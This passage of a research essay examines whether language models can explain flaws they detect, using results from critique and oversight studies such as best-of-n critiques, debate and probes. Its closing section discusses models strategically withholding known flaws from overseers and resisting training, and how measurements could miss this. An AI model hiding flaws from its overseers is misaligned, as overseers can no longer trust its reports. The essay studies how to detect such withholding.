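In another test, labelers wrote pairs of answers to the same question, one honest and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect, so the test did not rely on labelers to find the flaws. The researchers' largest model picked the honest answer in two ways. The first was to prefer the answer with the lower critiqueability score. The second was to draw n critiques of each answer at temperature 0.5 and prefer the answer whose best critique had the lower helpfulness score.

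The best-of-n helpfulness score became more accurate as n grew, but it never matched the critiqueability score. It appeared to level off below that score, so more samples would not have closed the gap, at least with this selector.

This is better evidence of a real gap than the results on ordinary summaries. In the related experiment on assisting labelers, the same labeler wrote both the honest and the misleading answer to a question. If that was also true here, the discriminator could not have gained much by recognising which labeler's work tends to draw criticism. It may still have detected signs that the writer meant to mislead.

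Accuracy may level off because some nitpicks score higher than the planted flaw. Suppose a critique naming the planted flaw always scores 0.8, n is so large that the model always finds the flaw, and 40% of answers, whether honest or misleading, get a nitpick that scores above 0.8. In the 60% of pairs where the honest answer has no such nitpick, the misleading answer gets the higher score and the choice is correct. In the 16% where both answers have one, the choice is correct half the time. In the remaining 24%, it is wrong. Accuracy therefore levels off at 68%, although the model has named the flaw in every pair. A severity score that ranked the planted flaw above every nitpick would raise accuracy to 100%.

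Saunders and colleagues likewise expected a severity model, or a reward model trained on comparisons, to do better on this test. They tried neither, so nobody knows how much of the remaining gap the selector caused. No humans took part in the test, so it also doesn't show that a person reading the best critiques would be limited in the same way.

The researchers ran this test because it bears on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems in which models argue for and against an answer in front of a human judge. In its simplest form, a model writes an answer, a critic writes one critique, and the judge accepts the answer only if the critique isn't helpful. The result suggests that on this task, training a model on these judgements would work less well than training it on people's direct judgements of the answers. The researchers don't conclude that debate will fail with larger models.

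They also point out that the summaries may have been a poor test of whether critiques give an advantage. If labelers miss flaws through occasional carelessness, a discriminator trained on enough of their labels can average out the mistakes, so critiques add little. Critiques should help more when labelers all miss the same kind of flaw, as with the undiscovered security vulnerability.

They suggest a logic problem called 2QBF as a cleaner test. The task is to decide whether some values for one group of variables make a formula true whatever values the other group takes. An answer proposes values for the first group, and a critique gives values for the second group that make the formula false. Anyone can check a critique by substituting the values, but knowing that no valid critique exists may require trying every combination of values for the second group. A discriminator should therefore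 be hard to train here, and sampling many critiques might well outperform it.

### Guessing with a human to check

C can also overstate what the critic has found. Because a human or a program checks the critiques before they count, the critic can propose flaws it has little confidence in and rely on the check to reject the false ones. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a bit of search against the truth, and suspect it made the CD gap negative on the easier synthetic tasks. They expected Cm to be lower than D on those tasks, because the model would have to judge its own critiques, but they didn't test this.

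For the sum 505,579 + 900,050, a critique of the wrong answer 1,505,629 has to name a wrong digit and its correct value. The answer has seven digits, each with nine other possible values, so there are 63 possible critiques, of which one is valid. A critic that cannot add could guess among them. If a program checks the guesses, the chance that at least one is right is 1.6% for one guess, 12% for eight and 80% for 100. On a pair with one right and one wrong answer, C would then choose correctly 90% of the time with 100 critiques, because it chooses the right answer when it has a valid critique and picks at random otherwise. A discriminator that also cannot add would be right 50% of the time.

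Guessing works even better in RACE, the reading task. In the published example, an answer covers two multiple-choice questions with four options each. If one of the two is answered wrong, only six critiques are possible, and eight random guesses include the correct critique 77% of the time.

In these cases C rises with n even though the critic has no knowledge to draw out, so the share closed would be meaningless. Free-form text has far more possible critiques, so pure guessing won't work. A critic can still benefit from stock objections that happen to fit many answers, such as the complaint about extraneous information.

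Saunders and colleagues expected this effect to be quite small for large models, since checking a critique is fairly simple and such models should learn to do it themselves. They also considered it a real advantage of involving a human. That is reasonable if the aim is to catch flaws, but the effect is a problem for measuring what the model could detect by itself.

C8 is less affected by lucky critiques than Ch8, where each extra critique is another chance to be right by luck. For C8, the human checks only one critique per answer, however many the model writes, so raising n from eight to 100 adds such chances only through the selector.

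A control would show how much luck contributes. People would judge critiques that the model wrote for a different answer to the same question, as if they were about the original answer. If C rises nearly as much with these mismatched critiques as with the real ones, most of the gain comes from objections that fit almost any answer, or from flaws that the two answers share.

### Voting on whether the answer is flawed

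Several recent papers sample many critiques of each answer but use them only to decide whether the answer is correct. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained mathematics critics to write a long analysis, a verdict on the solution and suggestions for fixing it. To test the effect of more critiques, they sampled 64 for each question and aggregated them. Performance rose by about 4% on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), but extra critiques helped much less on a set of olympiad problems.

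The combined critiques gave more accurate verdicts on solutions. A verdict can be correct even if none of the critiques names the real error, and the test did not check whether any did.

Majority voting can make a model much better at detecting flawed solutions without making its critiques better at identifying the flaw. Suppose each of 64 independent critiques has a 60% chance of calling a flawed solution wrong, but only a 5% chance of naming the actual error. A majority vote raises the chance of rejecting the solution from 60% to about 93%. Someone who reads a random critique from those that called the solution wrong still has only a 1 in 12 chance of learning what the error is.

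A vote over verdicts is a better discriminator, so its gains should be counted in D, where they would widen the CD gap. Counting them as critique performance would make the gap appear to have closed.

In *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a verifier writes 16 critiques of each solution, and the solution's score is the share of critiques that end in "True". These scores then weight a vote among 16 solutions. With a small solver model, the weighted vote was correct on 58.2% of problems across five benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary majority vote. With a larger solver, the figures were 63.0% and 61.8%.

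The paper also has evidence on the explanations, though only for the critiques used in training. A small model wrote these with access to the correct solution, and Yang and colleagues discarded any that reached the wrong verdict. They then read random samples of 30 and found the content acceptable in 80% of one set and 77% of another. So roughly one critique in five was flawed even though its verdict was correct.

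*RefCritic* shows more clearly that a critic's verdicts can improve without its feedback improving. Before training their final critics, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on about 10,000 examples whose verdicts were correct. They measured how often each critic judged solutions correctly and how many problems the original model solved after using the critic's feedback to revise its work.

| Model | Critic | Correct verdicts | Solved after revision |
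|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | – | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | The model itself | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fine-tuned critic | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | – | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | The model itself | 71.5% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Fine-tuned critic | 78.9% | 51.4% |

For Qwen, the verdicts improved by 29 percentage points and the revised solutions by half a point. For the DeepSeek model, the verdicts improved and the revisions got slightly worse. Tang and colleagues found that many critiques reached the right verdict through flawed or superficial reasoning, or located the error without giving useful guidance.

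The Qwen verdicts may also be less impressive than they look. The model solves only 14.4% of these problems, so if the test kept the natural mix of solutions, a critic that called every solution wrong would be correct about 86% of the time. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when a verifier trained on too many wrong solutions tended to reject everything.

To get more useful critiques, Tang and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning with a reward made up of two parts:

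reward = verdict reward + λ × refinement reward.

The verdict reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The refinement reward applies only when the critic correctly rejects a wrong solution. The model then revises the solution several times using the critique, and the reward is the share of revisions that are correct. The constant λ sets the weight of the refinement reward.

Rewarding only verdicts (λ = 0) raised Qwen's share of solved AIME problems after revision from 15.0% to 18.5%, so better verdicts and more useful feedback can develop together. Further training raised the share to 19.6% with the same reward and to 21.2% with the refinement reward added. The difference between these two results is the best evidence that the content of the critiques improved, but it isn't conclusive, because a critic can also help a revision by working out the right answer and revealing it. The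 researchers removed examples that risked revealing the answer from the initial training data.

The same kind of test could separate explanation from detection when the number of critiques varies. Researchers would select one critique from 1, 8 or 64 samples, keep the decision to revise fixed, and check whether the selected critique names the error more often as the number of samples grows.

### A null result on competition code

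McAleese and colleagues, the CriticGPT researchers, tried a measurement much like C on difficult programming-competition problems, where a test suite determines which answer is right. They sampled solutions until they had pairs in which one passed the tests and one failed. Contractors saw a critique of each solution and had up to 20 minutes to pick the passing one, but could not run the code.

The critiques did not help significantly. The plot shows a small effect, but it could be noise. Human accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, so better critiques had plenty of room to help.

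This result is only weak evidence about best-of-n, because the contractors saw just one sampled critique of each solution, from an early critic of GPT-4's size without Force Sampling Beam Search. The researchers suspect that an imbalance in computation explains the failure. They had to draw many samples to find passing solutions to such hard problems, but gave the critic only one attempt to find the bugs. They did not study in depth the effect of giving the critic more computation.

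The experiment also doesn't measure D, so the reported results are compatible with two explanations. Either a discriminator could have picked the passing solution and the critic was failing to explain something the model could detect, or it couldn't have and there was no gap to close. The results also leave open whether eight or 28 critiques would have raised C.

The same paper reports a much more positive result from a setting without a test suite. McAleese and colleagues drew one critique for each of a large set of ChatGPT responses that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of these tasks did not involve code. When a critique claimed a problem, another contractor reviewed the response with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases said the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of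 the responses that had been rated flawless. Prioritizing tasks whose critiques the reward model scored highly raised the chance of catching a problem and reduced invented problems, which is some evidence that selecting by score also works across tasks.

The two percentages cover different mixes of responses, since the 24% is measured only on those the critic had objected to. A contractor can also lower a rating because a mistaken critique sounds convincing. On the competition problems, such a critique would have led contractors to the wrong solution and counted against the critic. The experiment with the null result is therefore the stricter test, even though its setup was weaker.

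### Newer models

The 2022 measurement compared a discriminator, one critique and the best of several critiques on the same answers. A brief search found no repeat of this comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, though some recent benchmarks measure parts of it.

The closest test measures whether models can recognise bad experiments. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) reconstructed experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw. The edits are small, changing a median of 2% of the text. A model sees both versions and picks the sounder one, once in each order. Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, where random guessing would score 25%.

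The researchers then asked whether correct choices came with correct explanations. They looked at pairs where a model chose correctly in only one order, since those choices were the most likely to be lucky guesses. Another language model was given a description of the planted flaw and judged whether the first model's reasons for its correct choice identified that flaw. The more capable models identified it in over 86% of cases. The figure was 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

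So these models can usually explain what is wrong when they choose correctly, which suggests a small gap in this setting. But the setting makes explanation easy. With both versions side by side, the model can identify what changed and only has to work out which version is worse, whereas a critic reviewing one answer has to find the flaw first. The model also gave its choice and its reasons in the same response, so the choice may depend on the reasons. The figures cover only correct choices and don't show how often a model can detect a flaw but not explain it.

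The effect of the order is striking. Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of single presentations but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. It follows that for about 46% of pairs it was right in just one order. Since its reasons identified the flaw in 92% of those cases, there were roughly 42% of pairs on which it named the flaw in one order and preferred the flawed design in the other. In one published example, a model objected to leaving certain failures out of a win rate when the original design came first, then praised the same omission when the original came second. (The benchmark leaves out pairs that several models found easy, so such reversals are probably rarer on ordinary flaws.)

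Other benchmarks compare a model's reasoning with its final answer. *RPCBench* (2026) gives models recommendation requests that contain faulty premises. Across 31,172 responses from seven models, the final answer omitted 27% of the faulty premises that the model had detected in its reasoning. The rate ranged from 12% to 73% depending on the type of error. Li and colleagues found an average of 46% with other models and other kinds of faulty input. Neither figure measures how much sampling more critiques would add.

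The pairs in *Tampered ML* would suit a proper repeat, because each flaw has a written description and each flawed proposal has a sound version. A discriminator would score each proposal separately. The critic would write 1, 8 or 28 critiques of each, also separately, and a selector without access to the description would keep one. A judge would then compare that critique with the planted flaw. The critiques of the sound versions would show how often the critic invents a flaw.

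With 1,858 pairs and independent estimates of D and C, the standard error of the gap would be at most 1.6 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a five-point gap, but any estimate of the share closed by extra critiques would still be rough. A human check estimated that 86% of the pairs are valid, and the faulty ones would add some error.

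## What the gains from more samples say about latent ability

Coverage can't fall as n grows, because an extra critique may name a new flaw but can't undo an earlier success. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence of latent critique ability. The model may have been able to state the flaw all along but rarely did. It may instead have made many different guesses and relied on the selector to pick the right one, in which case the knowledge came from the selector. Or it may have repeated common complaints until one happened to fit. Different explanations can hold for different flaws in the same test set.

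The best test for latent ability is to choose among the samples with a selector no stronger than the critic, such as the critic's own helpfulness score, and to use a human or an answer key only to grade the chosen critique. If most of the gain remains, the knowledge was in the model. If the gain disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the critic may have guessed or may score nitpicks too highly.

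An experiment on factual questions shows how much the selector can matter. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company makes a certain vehicle. They drew 1,000 answers to each question and compared ways of choosing one. The probe in the table estimates from the model's activations whether an answer is correct.

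| How the answer is chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A single answer, always taking the most probable token | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| The answer to which the model gives the highest probability | 22.3% |
| The answer that the probe scores highest | 23.7% |
| A correct answer, whenever the samples include one | 44.3% |

Someone who already knew the answers could have doubled the models' accuracy, a gain of 23.1 percentage points, by picking from the samples. The probe, which uses only the model's activations, recovered 2.5 of those points. A better probe might recover more, but Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the remaining successes could be guesses. Coverage of critiques resembles the last row because it also depends on someone who already knows the flaw.

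Running the same procedure on sound answers is a good way to test whether the critic is guessing. A critic that guesses will make as many specific claims about a sound answer as about a flawed one, and a fallible selector will accept some of them. If accepted critiques increase with n nearly as fast on sound answers as on flawed ones, most of the gain is unrelated to the flaws. The test would not detect guessing if the selector were perfectly reliable, because it would reject every claim about a sound answer.

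Swapping critiques between answers reveals complaints that would fit many answers. A critique from an answer to a different question will fit only if it is very general. One from another answer to the same question, the control suggested earlier, can also fit because the two answers share a flaw. Matched pairs, each a flawed answer and its corrected version, avoid this problem. If people accept the same critique for both, it can't be about the corrected flaw.

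### When some flaws are harder to name than others

Even if the whole gain reflects latent ability, you can't tell from its early slope how large it will become. The table compares three imaginary test sets. In each, a single critique names 10% of the flaws.

| Chance that one critique names the flaw | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 8 | n = 28 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every flaw | 10% | 19% | 57% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
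| 20% for half the flaws, none for the rest | 10% | 18% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| 19% for half the flaws, 1% for the rest | 10% | 18% | 45% | 62% | 82% |

The second critique raises coverage by the average of p minus the average of p². For a given average of p, the average of p² is smallest when every flaw has the same p, so coverage at any n above 1 is lower when p varies between flaws. The effect is tiny at first, though. With 100 flaws, coverage at n = 2 has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is far too large to tell 19% from 18%.

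The difference between the last two rows matters more in practice. If half the flaws have no chance of being found, only a better critic will help. If those flaws each have a 1% chance per critique, coverage will eventually reach 100%, but the two curves are almost the same up to eight critiques.

Counting how many critiques name each flaw is more informative than measuring total coverage, but a count of zero doesn't prove that the model can't find the flaw. If each critique has a 1% chance of naming a flaw, all 28 critiques will miss it 75% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if none of n critiques names a flaw, the chance that a single critique would name it could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 10% for 28 critiques and 0.3% for 1,000.

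Work on sampled answers suggests that the probability of success often varies widely between problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples over four orders of magnitude, though the fitted curves were less exact than the scaling laws for training. If every problem had the same probability p of being solved by a single sample, coverage would go from 10% to 90% while n rose only 22-fold, whatever the value of p. Growth spread over a 10,000-fold increase requires some problems to be far harder than others.

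### Reading the same program eight times

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a preprint dated November 2026, measures how coverage and false alarms change as the number of readings grows. Zhaohe Dong, an independent researcher, directed the work, and an AI agent designed and ran the studies. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 short Python problems, which came with visible tests and a larger hidden set. The 110 programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones counted as defective, and 150 that passed both sets served as correct programs.

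The auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, received the specification, the visible tests and the program. It graded each finding as blocking or advisory, and a reading with at least one blocking finding flagged the program. A defect counts as found if at least one of K independent readings flags the program, so K corresponds to the n in best-of-n.

| | One reading | Eight readings | 95% interval for eight readings |
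|---|---|---|---|
| Defective programs flagged | 10.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% to 40.7% |
| Correct programs flagged | About 4.5% | 16.0% | 10.1% to 22.3% |

(The 4.5% follows from the ratio of gains that the paper reports.)

The curve was still rising when the readings stopped. The fourth reading added 2.9 percentage points, and the eighth and last added 1.9. Dong had decided in advance to call the curve flat only if the last reading added less than one point. The auditor flagged 33 defective programs at least once, 17 of them in only one of the eight readings.

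If every defect had a 10.7% chance of being flagged per reading, eight readings would find 60% of them, twice the actual figure, so some defects must be much harder to find than others. If the auditor could flag only 31% of the defects, each with a 34% chance per reading, the totals after one reading and after eight would match the actual results, but the eighth reading would add only 0.6 percentage points instead of the observed 1.9. The actual curve fits better with many defects that the auditor flags rarely than with defects it can never flag.

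The paper's fitted curve has a limit of 31.5%, which a ninth reading would reach if it added just 1.5 points. Dong treats that limit as an extrapolation. A separate statistical estimate in the paper also found no group of defects that the auditor could never flag. The first 20 readings, by three models, missed 57 of the 110 defects, while 40 readings by six models missed only 32.

The correct programs allow a rough version of the test on sound answers. If objections unrelated to the defect are equally common on both kinds of program, the share flagged because of the defect is

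(share of defective programs flagged − share of correct programs flagged) / (1 − share of correct programs flagged).

This gives 6.5% for one reading and 16.7% for eight. So more readings do find more defects, but roughly half of the recall at eight readings could come from objections that the auditor would also have raised to a correct program. The correction may be too large, because programs that pass every test can still have bugs. When Dong repeated the readings of the correct programs, the auditor flagged 20 of them. Two of the 20 gave a different result from the reference solution on an input that the auditor had named and the hidden tests had missed.

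These figures also don't show whether a flag named the right defect. The main study kept no text of the findings, so 30.0% is at best an upper limit on how often the auditor could have explained the failure.

#### Changing the model or the instructions

Changing the auditor or its instructions moved the results at least as much as extra readings did.

| Auditor | Readings | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
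|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with one added instruction | 8 | 60.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Three models together | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, counting advisory findings | 8 | 59.1% | 34.0% |

With four readings each, GPT-6 Astra flagged 11.5 percentage points more of the defective programs than Terra did, at about the same false-alarm rate. This suggests that using a stronger model can help more than taking further samples from a weaker one, although Astra's result comes from only four readings and may be due to chance.

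Adding an instruction to look for what the visible tests do not cover raised the auditor's recall by 31 points, compared with 19 points from seven extra readings, but it also more than doubled the false alarms. Terra may therefore have failed to flag some problems earlier because of where it looked and its criteria for blocking.

The two rows for Sonnet make a similar point. Judged by its blocking findings, Sonnet seems to miss nearly everything, but it had made some comment on more than half of the defective programs. It also commented on a third of the correct ones, so these comments are not necessarily evidence of knowledge. (The system ran Sonnet at temperature 0, which made its eight readings nearly identical, so the comparison with Terra is partly about sampling.)

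The auditor may have lacked information in many of the missed cases. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of the 57 cases missed by the first three models, the specification didn't settle what the hidden tests expected. In a further study, a model added one clarifying rule to the specification in 32 of these cases, and the auditor then correctly diagnosed nine, compared with none before. In all nine, the new rule agreed with the hidden tests. These cases came from only five problems, so the result is suggestive at best, but a coverage curve can level off because of the test set rather than the critic's ability.

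### Answers that never appear in the samples

For 56% of the questions in *Inside-Out*, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the true answer to the candidates and had the probe rank them again. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, even though none of the model's 1,000 samples had been correct. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only questions where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%.

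The probe was trained to recognize correct answers from the model's activations, so it could have learned facts during training. To prevent this, the researchers kept every person, book and company in the training questions out of the test questions. They also compared the probe with asking the model directly whether an answer was true. For the question of who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, one model gave a score of 0.980 to both the correct "Volvo Buses" and the incorrect "BMW Group", which makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked the correct answers first. Averaged over the three models, the probe measured about 40% more knowledge than the best method based on output probabilities, but the difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

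These results show that a model's activations can contain information that its samples almost never express. For those questions, no selector would have helped, because none of the samples was correct. If the true answer had always been among the candidates, choosing by the probe would have raised accuracy from 23.7% to 32.0%.

Later work shows that other methods can sometimes reach such answers. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can answer with or without writing out reasoning first. Reasoning increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer at every sample size up to 100, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Part of the effect doesn't depend on what the model writes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% of one set of questions correctly without reasoning, and 26.2% when the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think."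 repeated to the same length. Most of the benefit came from recalling related facts, which made the answer easier to retrieve. When those facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

Training can also bring out rare answers. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward three models for correct factual answers, then tested them on different facts. The table covers questions the models had at first answered incorrectly.

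| Correct answers in 128 samples before training | Answered correctly after training |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 13% |
| 9 to 16 | About 52% |
| 65 or more | About 84% |

The first row shows that a model may still be able to produce an answer that is missing from 128 samples. But some of these successes may be better guesses, and at least 87% of such questions were still answered incorrectly. With 256 samples, the untrained models could usually produce the answers that training had made reliable. Many of the answers that seemed to be missing therefore had a low but nonzero probability before training. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.005 per sample is absent from 128 samples about half the time.

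#### From facts to critiques

Sampling may work better for critiques than for facts. A model answering a factual question has to recall one of a few correct answers, while a critic has the flawed answer in front of it and can describe the flaw in many ways. But the critic first has to find the flaw, which can mean searching a long program for the right line. The factual questions in *Inside-Out* require no such search.

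Researchers could run the same experiment with critiques. They could sample 1,000 critiques of an answer with a planted flaw and check that none mentions the flaw. They could then add a correct critique written by a person and see whether the model's helpfulness score or a probe ranks it first. They should also add a false critique that the model never wrote, in case the scorer gives higher scores to any unfamiliar text.

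A high rank for a correct critique would be weaker evidence of what the model already knew than a high rank for a correct fact. The name "Volvo Buses" gives the model little to work out, so recognising it as correct depends mostly on prior knowledge. A critique that points to a division by zero on line 12 directs the model to the flaw, so recognising the critique as correct shows only that the model can verify the flaw. Establishing that the model had already detected it would also require a discriminator's score from before the critique was added.

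I would therefore not apply the 9% to critiques. What carries over is that knowledge can be present without appearing in 1,000 samples.

### Cannot and will not

One optimistic argument in online discussion of the 2022 results was that sampling and scoring should close much of the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them. Larger models could explain what smaller ones only detected, so the knowledge seemed accessible. Keeping the best of many critiques, and prompting the model to start from a quotation and explain step by step, might be enough to bring it out. On this view, the gap would be interesting only if it remained after all of these methods had been tried.

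The evidence only partly supports this. In the 2022 paper, choosing among eight critiques did better than using one, and CriticGPT's search, which forces the model to quote, later found more bugs. But a larger model's explanation doesn't show that the smaller model could have given it. Also, in the 2022 test with misleading answers, best-of-n helpfulness scores levelled off below the discriminator.

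In the same paper, however, Saunders and colleagues list problems that a model can't put into words among the limitations of their approach, and they say that the gap could remain large after much effort. Their concern includes intuitions like telling cats from dogs, but they considered it unclear whether the gap would close completely even for checking a mathematical proof. Drawing more samples won't help if no sentence can express what the discriminator has detected.

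A discriminator can still help locate a flaw of this kind. A researcher can rewrite one sentence of the answer at a time and see which change lowers the critiqueability score most. A human reviewer then knows where to look, though the score doesn't explain the flaw.

The 2022 models may also have been unable to produce some critiques because they learned by imitating labelers. Sampling from such a model mostly produces critiques that its labelers would have written. A model trained differently might put more of its knowledge into words.

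#### Flaws that a model withholds

A model might also be able to state a flaw but systematically leave it out. Training that rewards agreeable or fluent answers could cause this without any intention to deceive, by making certain objections extremely unlikely. Gekhman and colleagues suggest something similar for facts, where training after the initial stage may concentrate probability on one answer or reward style over accuracy. More worryingly, a model might have learned to hide flaws from its overseers.

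Either way, the model could be very unlikely to state the flaw at any temperature. Suppose a critique depends on one choice that leads to the flaw only once in a million draws at temperature 1. The critique then needs 50 ordinary tokens, each with a 99% chance of being right and a single wrong alternative. At a temperature of about 1.7, the critical choice leads to the flaw about 3 times in 10,000. But each ordinary token is right only 94% of the time, so the rest of the critique comes out intact in 4% of cases. About one draw in 86,000 therefore states the flaw, and no other temperature gives better odds. A researcher who drew 1,000 critiques would almost certainly see none that named the flaw and might conclude that the model lacked the knowledge to find it.

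Drawing more samples from the same prompt is therefore a poor way to tell inability from withholding, and changing the conditions is more promising. The researcher can ask directly about the suspected passage, start the critique for the model, or read its reasoning if that is available. In *MMPCBench*, for example, models often named an error in their reasoning but left it out of the response. If a small change like this makes the model state the flaw correctly, the model was already able to. The prompt mustn't give the flaw away, and the researcher should also try it on a sound version of the answer, since a leading question can make the model invent a flaw.

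Training a model on flaws that people have already identified is a stronger intervention than drawing more samples. If a small amount of training gets the model to name flaws that it never named before and that are very different from the ones it was trained on, it probably already had the ability to find them. A larger amount could have taught it that ability. If the training fails, the model may still have the ability, because a model that withholds flaws for strategic reasons might also resist the training or behave differently outside it.

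The CD gap can miss this kind of withholding entirely, because it depends on the discriminator reporting what the model has detected. If the model also answers "No" when asked whether a flawed answer has any flaws, D falls along with C, and the gap may look small or even closed. The researcher would need flaws known from another source, such as planted bugs, to notice that anything was missing. Even then, low scores on both measures would look the same as ordinary ignorance until another method, such as steering or further training, got the model to identify the flaws.
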